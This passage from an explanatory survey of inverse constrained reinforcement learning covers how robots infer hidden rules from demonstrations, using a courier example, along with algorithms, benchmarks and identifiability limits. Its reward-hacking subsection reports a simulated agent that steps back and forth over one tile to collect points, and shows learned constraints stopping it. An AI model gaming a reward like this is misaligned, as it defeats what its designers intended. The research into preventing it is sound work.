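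They chose 0.1 as a good balance, but they could judge this only because they knew the true rules of the grid. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, which reuses the greedy search, describes tuning the threshold as arguably the most critical step and gives a range of 0.01 to 2 from earlier literature. To qualify at 0.01, a ban needs to remove only 1% of expected trips, while at 2 it needs to remove 86%. In the courier example, a threshold of 0.01 leads to bans on both the basement and the room, while at 2 the ban on the room barely qualifies.

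The algorithm in that 2026 work also inferred false bans. The simulated travellers preferred either grass or rocks, and none could enter water. From 20 journeys on a 6-by-6 grid, the algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary tiles that neither group had happened to visit. In 50 further runs, about 87% of the tiles it marked were actually forbidden, and it found about 95% of the forbidden tiles.

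### People walking round an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry's second experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers who walked across a room to a fixed goal with an obstacle on the floor in their way. The researchers divided the floor into squares one foot wide and considered only bans on individual squares as possible constraints. They used ordinary IRL to learn the reward, rather than writing it by hand. The data for this step came from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so that any bans would represent what had changed.

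The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares as forbidden, but these made the rest unlikely to be visited. A lower threshold might have marked the others too, but it could also have added to the three clear squares that the algorithm had wrongly marked.

Scobee examined these three false bans more closely in his dissertation. The volunteers passed to the left of the obstacle more often than the model predicted from the obstacle alone. The false bans shifted the predicted paths to the left, so the learned bans fitted the walkers better than the real obstacle did. He suggests that some bias missing from the model influenced how people walked. It may have been a habit or a preference, but the algorithm can only explain avoidance by forbidding something, so it turned this tendency into three prohibitions. More recordings of the same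 people wouldn't necessarily correct this error, because they would show the same tendency.

### What the method takes for granted

Scobee and Sastry take the reward as given, including its scale. They leave β out of most of their formulas because they assume the reward already reflects how careful the expert is. The scale can change which constraints the algorithm infers. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, the model predicts that couriers who can't use the room will take the basement on 18% of trips. Closing the basement then reduces the divergence by 0.20, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm forbids the basement based on the same ten recordings.

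A comparison in the 2026 grass-and-rocks work suggests that assuming the wrong reward can make the inferred constraints much less accurate. On a 5-by-5 grid, a maximum likelihood method with one fixed reward recovered the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.25. The new method, which learned a separate reward for each group, had an error of 0.027. Most of the improvement probably came from learning the reward from the data rather than from separating the groups. When the new method learned a single reward for everyone, its error averaged 0.027 over 50 runs, compared with 0.023 when it learned two.

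The method also requires that no demonstration break the rule. Suppose that nine couriers use the corridor and one cuts through the patient's room. The nominal model predicted about nine trips through the room, so seeing only one is still very surprising. But the algorithm rejects a ban on the room because it would make the tenth recording impossible. The only other candidate is a ban on the basement, which would barely improve the fit to the recordings, so the algorithm returns no bans. Scobee and Sastry hoped that later work would handle rules that people usually but not always follow.

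The probability formula is exact only when each action has a predictable result. The researchers argued that it should remain a good approximation when chance has little effect on how the expert behaves. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extended the greedy method to actions with random results.

### Sampling better-paying paths

In its basic form, the earlier method of Chou and colleagues infers the forbidden set without probabilities, using paths that score better on the task's objective than the expert's. If the demonstration was optimal, each of these paths must break a rule somewhere.

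A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many paths that score better than the demonstrated one, so the program samples them with a technique called hit-and-run. It starts from one of these paths, changes it in a random direction by a random amount, checks that the result still scores better and is physically possible, and repeats. In the long run, this samples the whole set evenly.

The program then divides the space into cells and assigns each cell 1 if it is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The values along a demonstration must add up to 0, and the values along any path that scores better than the demonstration must add up to at least 1. Finding values that meet all these conditions is an integer program, a standard type of problem that existing software can solve. If each of the courier's routes is one cell, the corridor must be 0 and the room must be 1. The basement can be either,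 since it appears in no demonstration and no better-scoring path.

Chou and colleagues' conditions therefore don't determine whether the basement is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood is higher with the basement closed, and their method leaves it open only because of the threshold. The designers can't judge how confident to be from either a list of possibilities or a single best answer. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a method that infers a probability distribution over constraints instead.

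In the courier's case, suppose that every combination of bans on the room and the basement is equally likely at first. After ten corridor trips, the room is almost certainly forbidden, and the basement has a 62% chance of being forbidden too. After a hundred corridor trips, that chance rises to 99%, because couriers who were free to use the basement would be expected to use it about five times. The KL stopping rule gives the same result after ten trips as after a hundred.

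A long forbidden path also leaves unclear which part of it is forbidden. If the shortcut goes through a doorway and past a bed, the couriers' detour shows that at least one of these is off limits but not which. The likelihood method has the same difficulty, because banning either one removes the same trips. Chou and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by changing only a short piece of a demonstration. If a shorter path differs from a safe one in a single cell, that cell must be forbidden.

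One experiment measured how much paths shorter than the demonstrated ones help in inferring the forbidden set. It used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each of the 25 cells could be forbidden or allowed, which gives more than 33 million possible sets. The grid was small enough to list every shorter path instead of sampling them.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the cheaper paths |
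|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three sets differ in two cells. No task on this grid has a shorter path that passes through just one of those cells, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't show which set is correct.

Chou and colleagues also proved a general limit on what their approach can establish. A state can be proved forbidden only if every other state on the more efficient path is known to be safe. The forbidden state must therefore be within one step of safe ground. If the robot can move at most a distance Δx in one step, only the outermost layer of the forbidden region, of thickness Δx, can be proved forbidden. For continuous motion, this layer shrinks to the boundary. Demonstrations could establish that couriers may not step through the door of an operating theatre, but not that the middle of the room is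 forbidden. A robot that moves like the couriers can't reach the middle without crossing the outer layer, but one that takes longer steps might step over that layer.

The cost function can further limit what demonstrations reveal. If the expert minimises distance, a straight stretch of a demonstration gives no information about whether the areas beside it are forbidden, because no path is shorter than a straight line. In one experiment, the program couldn't prove that the areas along the long straight edges of a forbidden region were off limits. To fill such gaps, Chou and colleagues added an assumption that neighbouring cells tend to have the same status. This improved the maps in their experiments, but the inferred region was no longer guaranteed to stay inside the true one.

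The problem can be much easier when the relevant feature is known in advance. In another test, a simulated vehicle crossed hilly ground where it would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. The researchers had already specified slope as the relevant feature, so the program only had to find a limit on slope instead of a list of forbidden places. It recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration.

Human demonstrations were harder to learn from. People steered a simulated car around a box and between some trees, and their driving wasn't optimal. Chou and colleagues treated any path whose cost was less than 90% of the demonstration's as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, they steadily reduced the probability that a path was forbidden from one to zero. The errors were the largest in all their experiments, which they had expected because the program could now mislabel some paths.

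They considered the grid of cells their method's biggest weakness, since the number of cells grows rapidly with the number of dimensions. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) replaced the grid with constraints described by a few parameters. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues returned to the idea of using paths with higher rewards, this time for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. Their program learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then generates nearby paths with a higher reward. It trains a neural network on these paths as examples of what is probably forbidden, so no robot has to break the rule to provide them.

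## How do the methods cope with continuous, random and soft settings?

The greedy search compares candidate bans one at a time, so it needs a finite list of them. Anwar and colleagues wanted to learn constraints for robots such as the simulated Ant, whose state has 113 numbers and whose actions have 8. No list can cover every combination, so in 2020 they trained a neural network to score any state and action. Their method still assumed that actions never have random results and that experts never break the constraints. Later researchers have relaxed both assumptions, with mixed success.

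### A classifier in place of a list

The network is a classifier. For each state and action, it gives a number ζ(s, a) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the action is allowed. The score of a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single step with a score near zero brings the whole trajectory close to zero. This product replaces the yes-or-no test in Scobee and Sastry's formula, which gave a probability of zero to any path that broke a ban. The log-likelihood per recorded trip becomes

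L = average over expert trips of [β R(τ) + log ζ(τ)] − log Z,

where Z adds up exp(β R(τ)) ζ(τ) over every possible trip. To increase L, the program adjusts the network in the direction of the gradient:

∇L = average over expert trips of ∇ log ζ(τ) − average over learner trips of ∇ log ζ(τ).

The program trains the learner, a policy, to earn reward under the current classifier. It uses the learner's sample trips to estimate the sum over all possible trips, so it needs a simulator but no formula for how the robot moves. Each update raises the scores of what the expert does and lowers the scores of what the learner does, and the changes cancel out where the two behave alike.

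In the courier example, suppose the classifier has one score per route and all three start near 1. The learner goes through the room on 88% of trips, and the couriers never do. The gradient on log ζ is therefore −0.88 for the room, +0.88 for the corridor and −0.01 for the basement. Once the room's score has fallen to almost zero, the learner takes the basement on 5% of trips, and the basement's gradient becomes −0.05. Unless something prevents it, training would slowly push the basement's score towards zero too.

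Anwar and colleagues prevent this with a sparsity term, which applies a penalty of δ for each unit by which a score falls below 1. Closing the room would improve the log-likelihood by about 2.1, and closing the basement by only 0.05. If the penalty applied once per route, setting δ to 0.1 would therefore close the room and leave the basement open, much as the stopping threshold did in the greedy search.

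### Why training is unstable

The program has to solve three nested problems. The innermost is to find a policy that maximizes reward minus a penalty of λ for each unit of cost. The middle one is to adjust λ until the policy stays within its limit. The outermost is to adjust the classifier, which changes the costs, so the program must solve the inner two again. Some researchers count the policy and λ as a single level and call the problem bi-level.

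The levels interfere with each other. In the hospital with a 20% allowance, the robot switches from always crossing the room to never crossing it as λ passes 2, so the program keeps raising and lowering λ. Anwar and colleagues reward the policy for some randomness, which makes this switch more gradual, but λ and the policy still affect each other. The classifier's gradient is correct only if the policy has finished adapting to the current classifier, and waiting for that at every update would take too long.

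They therefore reuse old trips for several classifier updates and reweight each step by its new score divided by its old one. If a step's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, it counts half as much. These weights become unreliable as the classifier changes, so the program stops updating the classifier and trains a new policy once the KL divergence between the old and new policies passes a limit. Removing either the reweighting or the early stopping hurt performance in tests on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot.

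The cost limit can't be zero, because the classifier's scores never quite reach 1 and so even a trip that breaks no constraints has some cost. If each of 200 steps scores 0.999, the whole trip scores about 0.82 and has a cost of about 0.18. Anwar and colleagues aimed for hard constraints but had to train with a small positive limit.

### Reward hacking and transfer

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend. Anwar and colleagues tested whether a learned constraint could prevent it on a small rectangular track, where an agent gets 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile. The designer wants the agent to drive clockwise, but an ordinary learner steps back and forth over one tile and earns more than the expert. With constraints learned from demonstrations of proper laps, the agent matched the expert. A ban on driving anticlockwise would be enough to produce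 this result. The method could prevent this behaviour only because the demonstrators hadn't engaged in it.

The researchers also trained the HalfCheetah and Ant robots, which move backwards more easily than forwards, and forbade them to go more than 3 units behind the start. Their method again matched the expert. So did a simpler comparison method, which trains a network to tell expert behaviour from the learner's and adds the logarithm of its output to the reward. The two methods differed only when their constraints were transferred to the damaged Ant and the point-shaped robot, where the comparison method's constraints proved far too broad.

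### When actions have random results

The plain maximum entropy model gives each complete trip a probability based on its reward, which leads to wrong predictions when chance affects the reward. Suppose a courier can take the 6-step corridor or a lift. The lift route takes 3 steps if the lift is waiting and 15 if it isn't, with equal chances, so it averages 9. The 3-step trip has such a high reward that the model predicts 91% of couriers will take the lift, as if they could choose to find it waiting. If the recordings show every courier taking the corridor, the program wrongly infers that the lift is forbidden.

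The remedy is to use causal entropy, which measures how unpredictable each action is given only what the agent knows at that moment. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends it for this reason whenever transitions are random. The plain version also counts the environment's own randomness as if it were the agent's, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) warns that this "bonus entropy" can draw a learned policy towards unpredictable places. With causal entropy and β = 1, the model is

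π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),
Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)],
V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

where s′ is the next state. The expectation averages over luck before the courier chooses. The lift is then worth −9 and the corridor −6, and the model expects 5% of couriers to take the lift. Its absence from the recordings is unsurprising, and the program leaves it open.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, by David McPherson, Kaylene Stocking and Shankar Sastry, builds this model into the greedy search. The program works backwards from the last time step and calculates the effect of every candidate ban in one pass, so it takes no more computation than the earlier method. It also allows for experts who accept some risk. Each constraint now limits the chance that an action will lead to a forbidden state, and the program sets that limit to the lowest value consistent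 with the recordings. If the riskiest step any courier took had a 5% chance of ending on a wet floor, the program infers a tolerance of 5%.

A 2021 test used 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a different, random direction. The first five bans the program inferred were correct. The sixth was false, and the program missed real bans in areas the demonstrations never reached. The researchers fixed the risk tolerance at 25% for every cell, so the test didn't show whether the program could learn a tolerance.

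This method needs a finite list of states, and its running time grows with the cube of their number. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) extended causal entropy to continuous settings with neural networks. The learner must match how often the expert encounters certain features, and the penalty on a feature rises when the learner encounters it more often than the expert does. These penalties, which are Lagrange multipliers, make up the learned cost. This removes one of the three levels, although subtracting the cost from the reward also brings the method close to ordinary IRL.

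On a grid where the environment sometimes ignored the agent's move, the method based on causal entropy lost only a little reward as the randomness increased, while two methods based on plain entropy got much worse. It also reportedly did better on most of five simulated robots. With the best setting, the Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker robots never broke the constraint, a swimming robot broke it on 0.2% of time steps, and a pendulum on 11%. But plain and causal entropy are the same for these robots because they move predictably, so something else must explain the improvement. The results also depended on how strongly the program rewarded randomness. With other values of that setting, the swimming robot broke the constraint on 11% to 33% of time steps.

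### When experts sometimes break the rule

In a random world, even a careful expert may sometimes enter a forbidden area. The hospital may also deliberately allow a few crossings. A method that learns hard bans must treat the room as allowed if even one recorded courier crosses it. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, instead learn soft constraints, such as using no more than 3 units of energy on average.

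Their program alternates between two phases. First, it finds the best policy under the current cost function and adds it to a collection. Then it changes the cost function to raise the cost of the collected policies as much as possible while keeping the expert's average cost within the limit. Multiplying the cost function and the limit by the same positive number doesn't change the constraint, so the researchers fix the limit in advance and learn only the cost function.

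Suppose the limit is 0.2, costs can't exceed 1, and couriers cross the room on 20% of trips. The learner's first policy crosses every time. The program can raise the room's cost to 1, because the couriers' average cost is then 0.2, which is still within the limit. The learner's average cost is 1, far over the limit, so its next policy crosses on only 20% of trips.

Gaurav and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their method converges to the expert's behaviour if only one policy can earn the expert's reward. This version raises the cost of the lowest-cost policy in the collection, which is hard to compute. The practical version raises the average cost of the whole collection instead, but loses the guarantee of convergence. They found that adjusting a Lagrange multiplier made the learned cost oscillate, so they used a fixed penalty that applies only when the expert's average cost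 is over the limit.

Gaurav and colleagues knew the true constraint in four small tests, so they could measure the error directly. On one grid, their method's mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.21 for Anwar and colleagues' method. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the errors were 0.02 and 0.21. Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that the older method might have done better with more tuning, since they mostly used its published settings. Their method learns only one constraint at a time. They also expect that if the experts performed poorly, it would learn a false constraint that made the poor performance look optimal.

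### Representing uncertainty, and a common benchmark

A score of 0.5 from the classifier could reflect either conflicting evidence or no evidence. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) replaced the single score with a probability distribution over scores. For each state and action, its network outputs two positive numbers that define a Beta distribution between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50) both average 0.5, but the first is flat and the second lies almost entirely between 0.4 and 0.6.

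The exact distribution over constraints is too hard to compute, so the program trains an approximation using variational inference. This method rewards distributions that explain the demonstrations and penalises those that are far from a starting guess. The policy must then satisfy constraints drawn from the distribution, which makes it more cautious where the evidence is weak. Later confidence-aware methods let the designer choose the confidence level.

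The same researchers built a benchmark of five simulated robots and a highway driving task. The table gives the average reward before any violation over 100 runs, with the share of runs that broke the constraint in brackets. "Maximum entropy" is Anwar and colleagues' own method, and "reward penalty" is the method that did well in their original tests but failed on transfer.

| Task | Reward penalty | Plain classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
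|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,480 (0%) | 870 (47%) | 3,020 (40%) | 3,810 (0%) |
| Ant | 7,210 (0%) | 12,000 (0%) | 8,550 (0%) | 13,700 (2%) |
| Pendulum | 0.9 (100%) | 5.7 (58%) | 1.0 (73%) | 6.6 (39%) |
| Walker | 28 (0%) | 49 (0%) | 127 (19%) | 93 (7%) |
| Swimmer | 578 (42%) | 141 (84%) | 64 (88%) | 191 (59%) |
| Highway, speed | −19.3 (14%) | −0.3 (33%) | 1.0 (31%) | −0.9 (24%) |
| Highway, distance | −17.0 (19%) | 3.8 (33%) | 2.2 (41%) | 4.6 (31%) |

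The variational method did best overall, but it still broke the rule in 59% of runs with the swimming robot and in about a quarter to a third of highway runs. The reward penalty had the fewest violations on the highway only because it made the car drive badly. When Liu and colleagues added rule-breaking trips to the HalfCheetah demonstrations, every method got worse. The maximum entropy method held up best, but it did much worse once 80% of the trips contained violations.

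Baert and colleagues later ran their causal entropy method on the same highway task and reported that it beat the others by a wide margin. Their violation rates aren't comparable with those in the table because Baert and colleagues count the share of time steps with violations rather than the share of runs.

### What the benchmarks measure

In the highway task, the surrounding traffic comes from recordings of real drivers on German motorways, but the demonstrations come from a program. Liu and colleagues set a rule, either to stay at or below 40 metres per second (144 km/h) or to keep at least 20 metres from other cars, and trained the program to drive with full knowledge of it. Nobody knows exactly which constraints the real drivers followed, so if their trips had been the demonstrations, researchers couldn't have checked whether a method had learned the right ones. Baert and colleagues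 point out that some scenarios begin with the car already breaking the rule, so even the expert program can't avoid every violation.

The robot tasks work the same way. Most of their hidden constraints are lines that the robot must not cross, and the demonstrators are trained agents. Liu and colleagues also chose limits that an agent unaware of them would tend to break. These are easier to discover because the learner keeps encountering them. A rule that rarely affects the best route, such as the diagonal-move constraint that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed, would be a harder test.

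Good results on these benchmarks therefore show that a program can recover a simple rule that another program obeyed. Human norms are often less simple. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes drivers merging onto a motorway, where the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather, whereas the benchmark requires 20 metres in all conditions.

### Comparisons from 2026

Most of these methods need trial and error, but the method of Zhang and colleagues doesn't. It generates higher-reward paths near the demonstrations. A short path can earn a high reward but end somewhere that reduces later rewards, as when a courier saves two steps by entering a dead end. The method therefore adds the estimated value of where the path ends, and keeps only paths that still score higher than the expert's.

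In October 2026, they compared this method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed set of recordings but needs some that may contain violations. Both methods had 50,000 recorded expert steps, and ICSDICE had 200,000 more from worse policies. Across five simulated robots, the new method reduced violations by 35% to 97%. In one Ant task, violations fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000 steps while the reward rose slightly.

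In four simulated mazes, the researchers also checked the learned maps against the true forbidden areas. They divided the area that both maps marked as forbidden by the area that either map marked, so a perfect match gives 1. Their method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. For every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15% of the maze as forbidden, so the comparison tests whether a method ranks places correctly, but not whether it can work out how much of the maze is forbidden.

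In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) tested several methods on human demonstrations. They objected to multiplying scores along a trajectory, because one unfamiliar step can make the whole trajectory count as unsafe and leave the agent with no incentive to return to safety. Their method, SafeQIL, adjusts Q-values (estimates of the total future reward from taking an action in a state) rather than learning an explicit constraint.

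SafeQIL trains a network to estimate how likely it is that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The agent earns the task reward in familiar states and mostly receives a penalty in unfamiliar ones, equal to the negative logarithm of that estimate. The penalty is 0.7 for an estimate of 0.5 and 4.6 for an estimate of 0.01. SafeQIL also discourages Q-values in unfamiliar states from rising above the value of a similar demonstrated state, so a large reward is less likely to draw the agent there. An agent that enters unfamiliar states can still increase its expected return by going back to familiar ones.

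The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations by keyboard for each of four simulated tasks. The table shows the average reward, with the safety cost in brackets.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 5.3 (34) | 21.9 (63) | 27.5 (49) | 11.4 (0) |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 (29) | 26.3 (5) | 58.8 (392) | 24.3 (0) |
| Press buttons | −3.8 (70) | −14.1 (35) | 19.5 (299) | 14.1 (0) |
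| Push an object | −0.6 (57) | −9.1 (56) | 1.5 (245) | 7.5 (0) |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task, and lower than the unconstrained agent. The variational method was clearly better at circling, earning about the same reward at a much lower cost. On the button and pushing tasks, SafeQIL acted so cautiously that its reward was negative. The human demonstrators completed all four tasks at no safety cost, which no program came close to doing. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and SafeQIL's cost on the button task varied widely between them.

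Nearly every method performed worse when Papadopoulos and Vouros increased the number of human demonstrations to 80, 160 and 320 on two of the tasks. They suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, leading to different actions in the same situation. The simulator's designers had still written the hidden rules in these tasks, but a person's way of obeying them was less consistent than a trained agent's.

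## Can behaviour show whether something was forbidden, disliked or impossible?

Couriers who always avoid a patient's room may be obeying a rule, or they may dislike sickrooms, or the door may be locked. An ICRL program returns a constraint in all three cases. Researchers call this a problem of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could single out the true constraint or reward. More recordings can correct an unrepresentative sample, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same recordings.

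### What a known reward leaves open

Some ambiguity remains even if the program knows the reward, the couriers are perfectly efficient, and everyone agrees that they are following rules. For example, efficient couriers would skip the basement whether or not it was closed. Liu and colleagues' survey shows three different forbidden regions that all fit one recorded path, but only the region across the direct route explains why the expert took a longer way. ICRL programs usually look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations, as Papadopoulos and Vouros note, but a hospital may have more rules than can be inferred from its couriers' routes.

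Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which cost functions fit an expert's behaviour. They start from the advantage of an action,

Aʳ(s, a) = Qʳ(s, a) − Vʳ(s).

Here Vʳ(s) is the expected total reward from following the expert's policy from state s, and Qʳ(s, a) is the expected total from taking action a once and following the expert's policy afterwards. A positive advantage means that the action pays more than what the expert does. Qᶜ and Vᶜ are the same quantities for cost. A cost function belongs to the feasible cost set if it meets these conditions in every state:

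| Action | Condition on its cost |
|---|---|
| The expert uses it | Qᶜ(s, a) = Vᶜ(s) |
| The expert never uses it, and it pays more (Aʳ > 0) | Qᶜ(s, a) > Vᶜ(s) |
| The expert never uses it, and it pays no more (Aʳ ≤ 0) | Qᶜ(s, a) ≤ Vᶜ(s) |

If each of the courier's routes counts as a single action, the corridor has an advantage of 0, the room +2 and the basement −3. Since the couriers are assumed to be optimal, the room must have a higher cost than the corridor. Under a hard constraint the corridor has zero cost, so any positive cost for the room is enough. Costs of 0.1 and 100 are both in the set, and both forbid the room.

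The basement's place in the table comes from a convention, since the evidence doesn't settle it. Yue, Li and Liu define their "feasible" set to include only the cost functions with the fewest costly actions. If the hospital really has closed the basement, the true cost function is not in that set.

They are less consistent about ties. Their table gives no extra cost to an unused route that is exactly as good as the expert's, but in discussing an example they say that such a route must break the constraint. The table is right for an optimal expert, because a courier with two equally short corridors can always use the same one. The other reading suits an expert who picks at random between equal options. Such a courier would have only a 1 in 512 chance of using the same corridor on ten trips in a row, so a corridor that stays empty is probably closed.

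The conditions also assume that the constraint is hard or that the expert never randomises. Couriers with a 20% allowance use both the room and the corridor, so the top row of the table would wrongly give the two routes equal costs.

An expert who makes mistakes can reveal more than a perfect one. A noisy courier would occasionally use the basement if it were open, so never seeing the courier there is evidence that it isn't. This evidence weakens quickly as the route gets longer. Under the maximum entropy model with β = 1, a courier would choose a route 30 steps longer than the corridor about once in ten trillion trips.

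### When a dislike looks like a ban

Now suppose that the hospital has no rule about the room, but that crossing it feels as bad to a courier as w extra steps. The detour takes L steps and crossing saves d of them. An efficient courier refuses to cross only if

−L ≥ −(L − d) − w, which means w ≥ d.

A courier who turns down savings of 2, 5 and 8 steps must therefore have a dislike w worth at least 8 steps, but the recordings set no upper limit on w. A prohibition acts like an infinite w, so refusals alone can never distinguish it from a dislike stronger than the largest saving the courier turned down.

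A single crossing when more steps are at stake can show that a courier was not following an absolute prohibition. Suppose a burst pipe lengthens the detour around the room to 40 steps, and one courier crosses the room in 4 steps instead. This saves 36 steps, so w is between 8 and 36.

This test would not rule out a rule with an exception for emergencies. To find out whether the courier crosses whenever it saves enough steps or only in an emergency, the designers would need trips with equal savings but different reasons. A courier who then crosses with an urgent blood sample but not with clean laundry is responding to the reason for the trip.

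In 2025, Yue and colleagues described which penalties fit an expert's behaviour, using the same approach as for the costs. A correction to the reward is feasible if the expert's actions are best under the corrected reward. If the correction applies only to the room, any penalty of at least 2 fits the recordings as well as a ban does.

The same ambiguity appears when actions are continuous. The method of Zhang and colleagues builds on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best choice under a constraint c ≤ 0. Leaving out the terms for how the system moves, they are

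∇r = λ∇c, λ ≥ 0 and λc = 0.

The last condition makes the multiplier λ zero unless the expert is right at the limit. A driver who does 80 km/h on an open road shows only that the limit isn't below 80. A driver who does exactly 100 may be held back by a limit of 100, or may be choosing the best speed when there is no limit but each extra km/h carries a penalty of λ. Both cases satisfy ∇r = λ∇c, so we can't tell them apart from one journey.

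Several journeys might show whether a driver faces a limit or a penalty. A driver who obeys a limit of 100 km/h stays at 100 however late they are, and λ rises as saving time becomes more valuable. A driver who faces a fixed penalty on every km/h goes faster as time becomes more valuable. But if the penalty applies only above 100, the driver also stays at 100 until the time saved is worth more than the penalty, which is the same bound as in the courier example.

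### A courier who makes mistakes

With a noisy courier, the evidence comes in degrees. If β = 1 and there are only two routes, the probability of refusing a saving of d steps is

1 / (1 + exp(d − w)).

The table shows how probable a run of refusals is under different explanations.

| Explanation | 10 refusals of 2 steps | 100 refusals of 2 steps | 10 refusals of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3 | 0.04 | below 10⁻¹³ | below 10⁻²¹ |
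| Penalty of 6 | 0.83 | 0.16 | below 10⁻⁹ |
| Penalty of 10 | 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Prohibition | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten refusals to save 2 steps are strong evidence against a penalty of 3 but very weak evidence against a penalty of 6. If a designer initially thought a penalty of 3, a penalty of 6 and a prohibition were equally likely, their probabilities after the ten refusals would be about 2%, 44% and 53%.

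Observing refusals of a larger saving helps much more than observing more refusals of a small one. To make a prohibition 20 times as well supported as a penalty of 10, the designers would need about 8,900 refusals of a 2-step saving, but only 24 refusals of an 8-step saving. This is one reason researchers look for demonstrations of varied tasks. However, with any finite record, some penalties are too large to rule out.

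In this model, one crossing reduces the likelihood of a prohibition to zero. That is too strict for people, who sometimes break rules they accept. Suppose couriers break a real ban on 1% of trips, regardless of the saving. A courier who only dislikes crossing, with a penalty of 6, crosses on 1.8% of trips when the saving is 2 steps, so the two are hard to tell apart. When the saving is 8 steps, the courier who dislikes crossing does so on 88% of trips, while the rule-breakers still cross on 1%. A crossing rate that changes little with the saving therefore indicates a rule that people sometimes break, rather than a dislike. This test would fail if people broke rules more often when they had more to gain, as many drivers do when they are late.

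### Locked doors, ignorance and habit

Making a shortcut more valuable doesn't help to distinguish a prohibition from an inability. A courier can't go through a locked door, whether it would save 2 steps or 200. The likelihood formula gives a forbidden path zero probability, which is also the right probability for an impossible path, so the two explanations fit every possible set of recorded routes equally well.

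An accurate model of what the expert can do would solve this problem, but the designers' map may show a door without showing that it is locked. To learn why a courier avoided the door, they would need evidence beyond the route, such as the courier trying the handle, or what the courier does after someone unlocks the door.

Standard tests don't check whether a program can make this distinction. Liu and colleagues describe how researchers add obstacles to a grid map and check whether their algorithms can locate them. In the grass-and-rocks experiment of *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, the "forbidden" water tiles were impassable. The program marked them as constraints and also gave water a negative weight in both groups' rewards. It thus recorded the same avoidance as both a prohibition and a dislike, although travellers who can't enter water can't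 show whether they dislike it. If the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, the program makes the opposite error and treats a passable tile that the travellers merely disliked as a wall.

Ignorance has similar effects. A courier who doesn't know that the room has a second door will walk round the room, however much a shortcut through it would save. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't mean that someone wanted to fail, although economists often infer what people want from what they choose.

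They also warn that repeated suboptimal actions cause errors in methods that treat people as rational apart from random noise. Habit can produce this kind of repetition. Suppose the room is open and nobody minds crossing it. If a noisy courier decides afresh on each trip, with a 12% chance of taking the corridor, the chance of taking it ten times in a row is about 6 in 10 billion. But if the courier chooses once, on the first day, and then repeats that choice, the chance of ten corridor trips is still 12%. Counting those trips as ten separate decisions therefore overstates the evidence for a ban by a factor of about 200 million. One recording from each of ten couriers would be better evidence than ten recordings of the same courier, unless all ten learned the route from the same colleague.

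The right response for the robot depends on which explanation is true:

| Why the couriers avoid the room | If the saving grows | Should the robot cross? |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids it | They still avoid it | No |
| They dislike sickrooms | They cross once the saving is large enough | Yes, if it bothers only the couriers |
| The door is locked to them | They still avoid it | Yes, if the robot has permission and a key |
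| They don't know the way | They still avoid it | Yes |
| Habit | They may never notice the saving | Yes |

### Demonstrators with fewer options than the robot

Some methods make the opposite assumption from ICRL. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies demonstrators who know what they are doing but have poor controls. For example, a joystick may move a robot arm along only one axis at a time, which makes the demonstration slow and jerky. The robot can take all the actions available to the demonstrator and more, and the aim is for it to learn the demonstrator's goal without learning these limits.

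Their method learns a reward that depends only on states, so the robot doesn't have to copy the demonstrator's actions. A state that is k steps from the end of a demonstration gets the value δᵏ, where δ is between 0 and 1, and the robot earns reward by moving to states with higher values. States that no demonstrator visited would normally have low values, which would discourage the robot from exploring them. The method instead estimates their values from more reliable states that come before and after them on the robot's path.

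In one test, the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right on a grid, and followed two edges to the opposite corner. The robot could also move diagonally. The new method found the diagonal shortcut, while all the comparison methods stayed on the demonstrated path. In a maze where demonstrators had a tenth of the robot's range of acceleration, the robot reached the goal in every trial and always used actions outside the demonstrators' range. On a real robot arm, a policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds to pick up an object, and the new method took 12 seconds.

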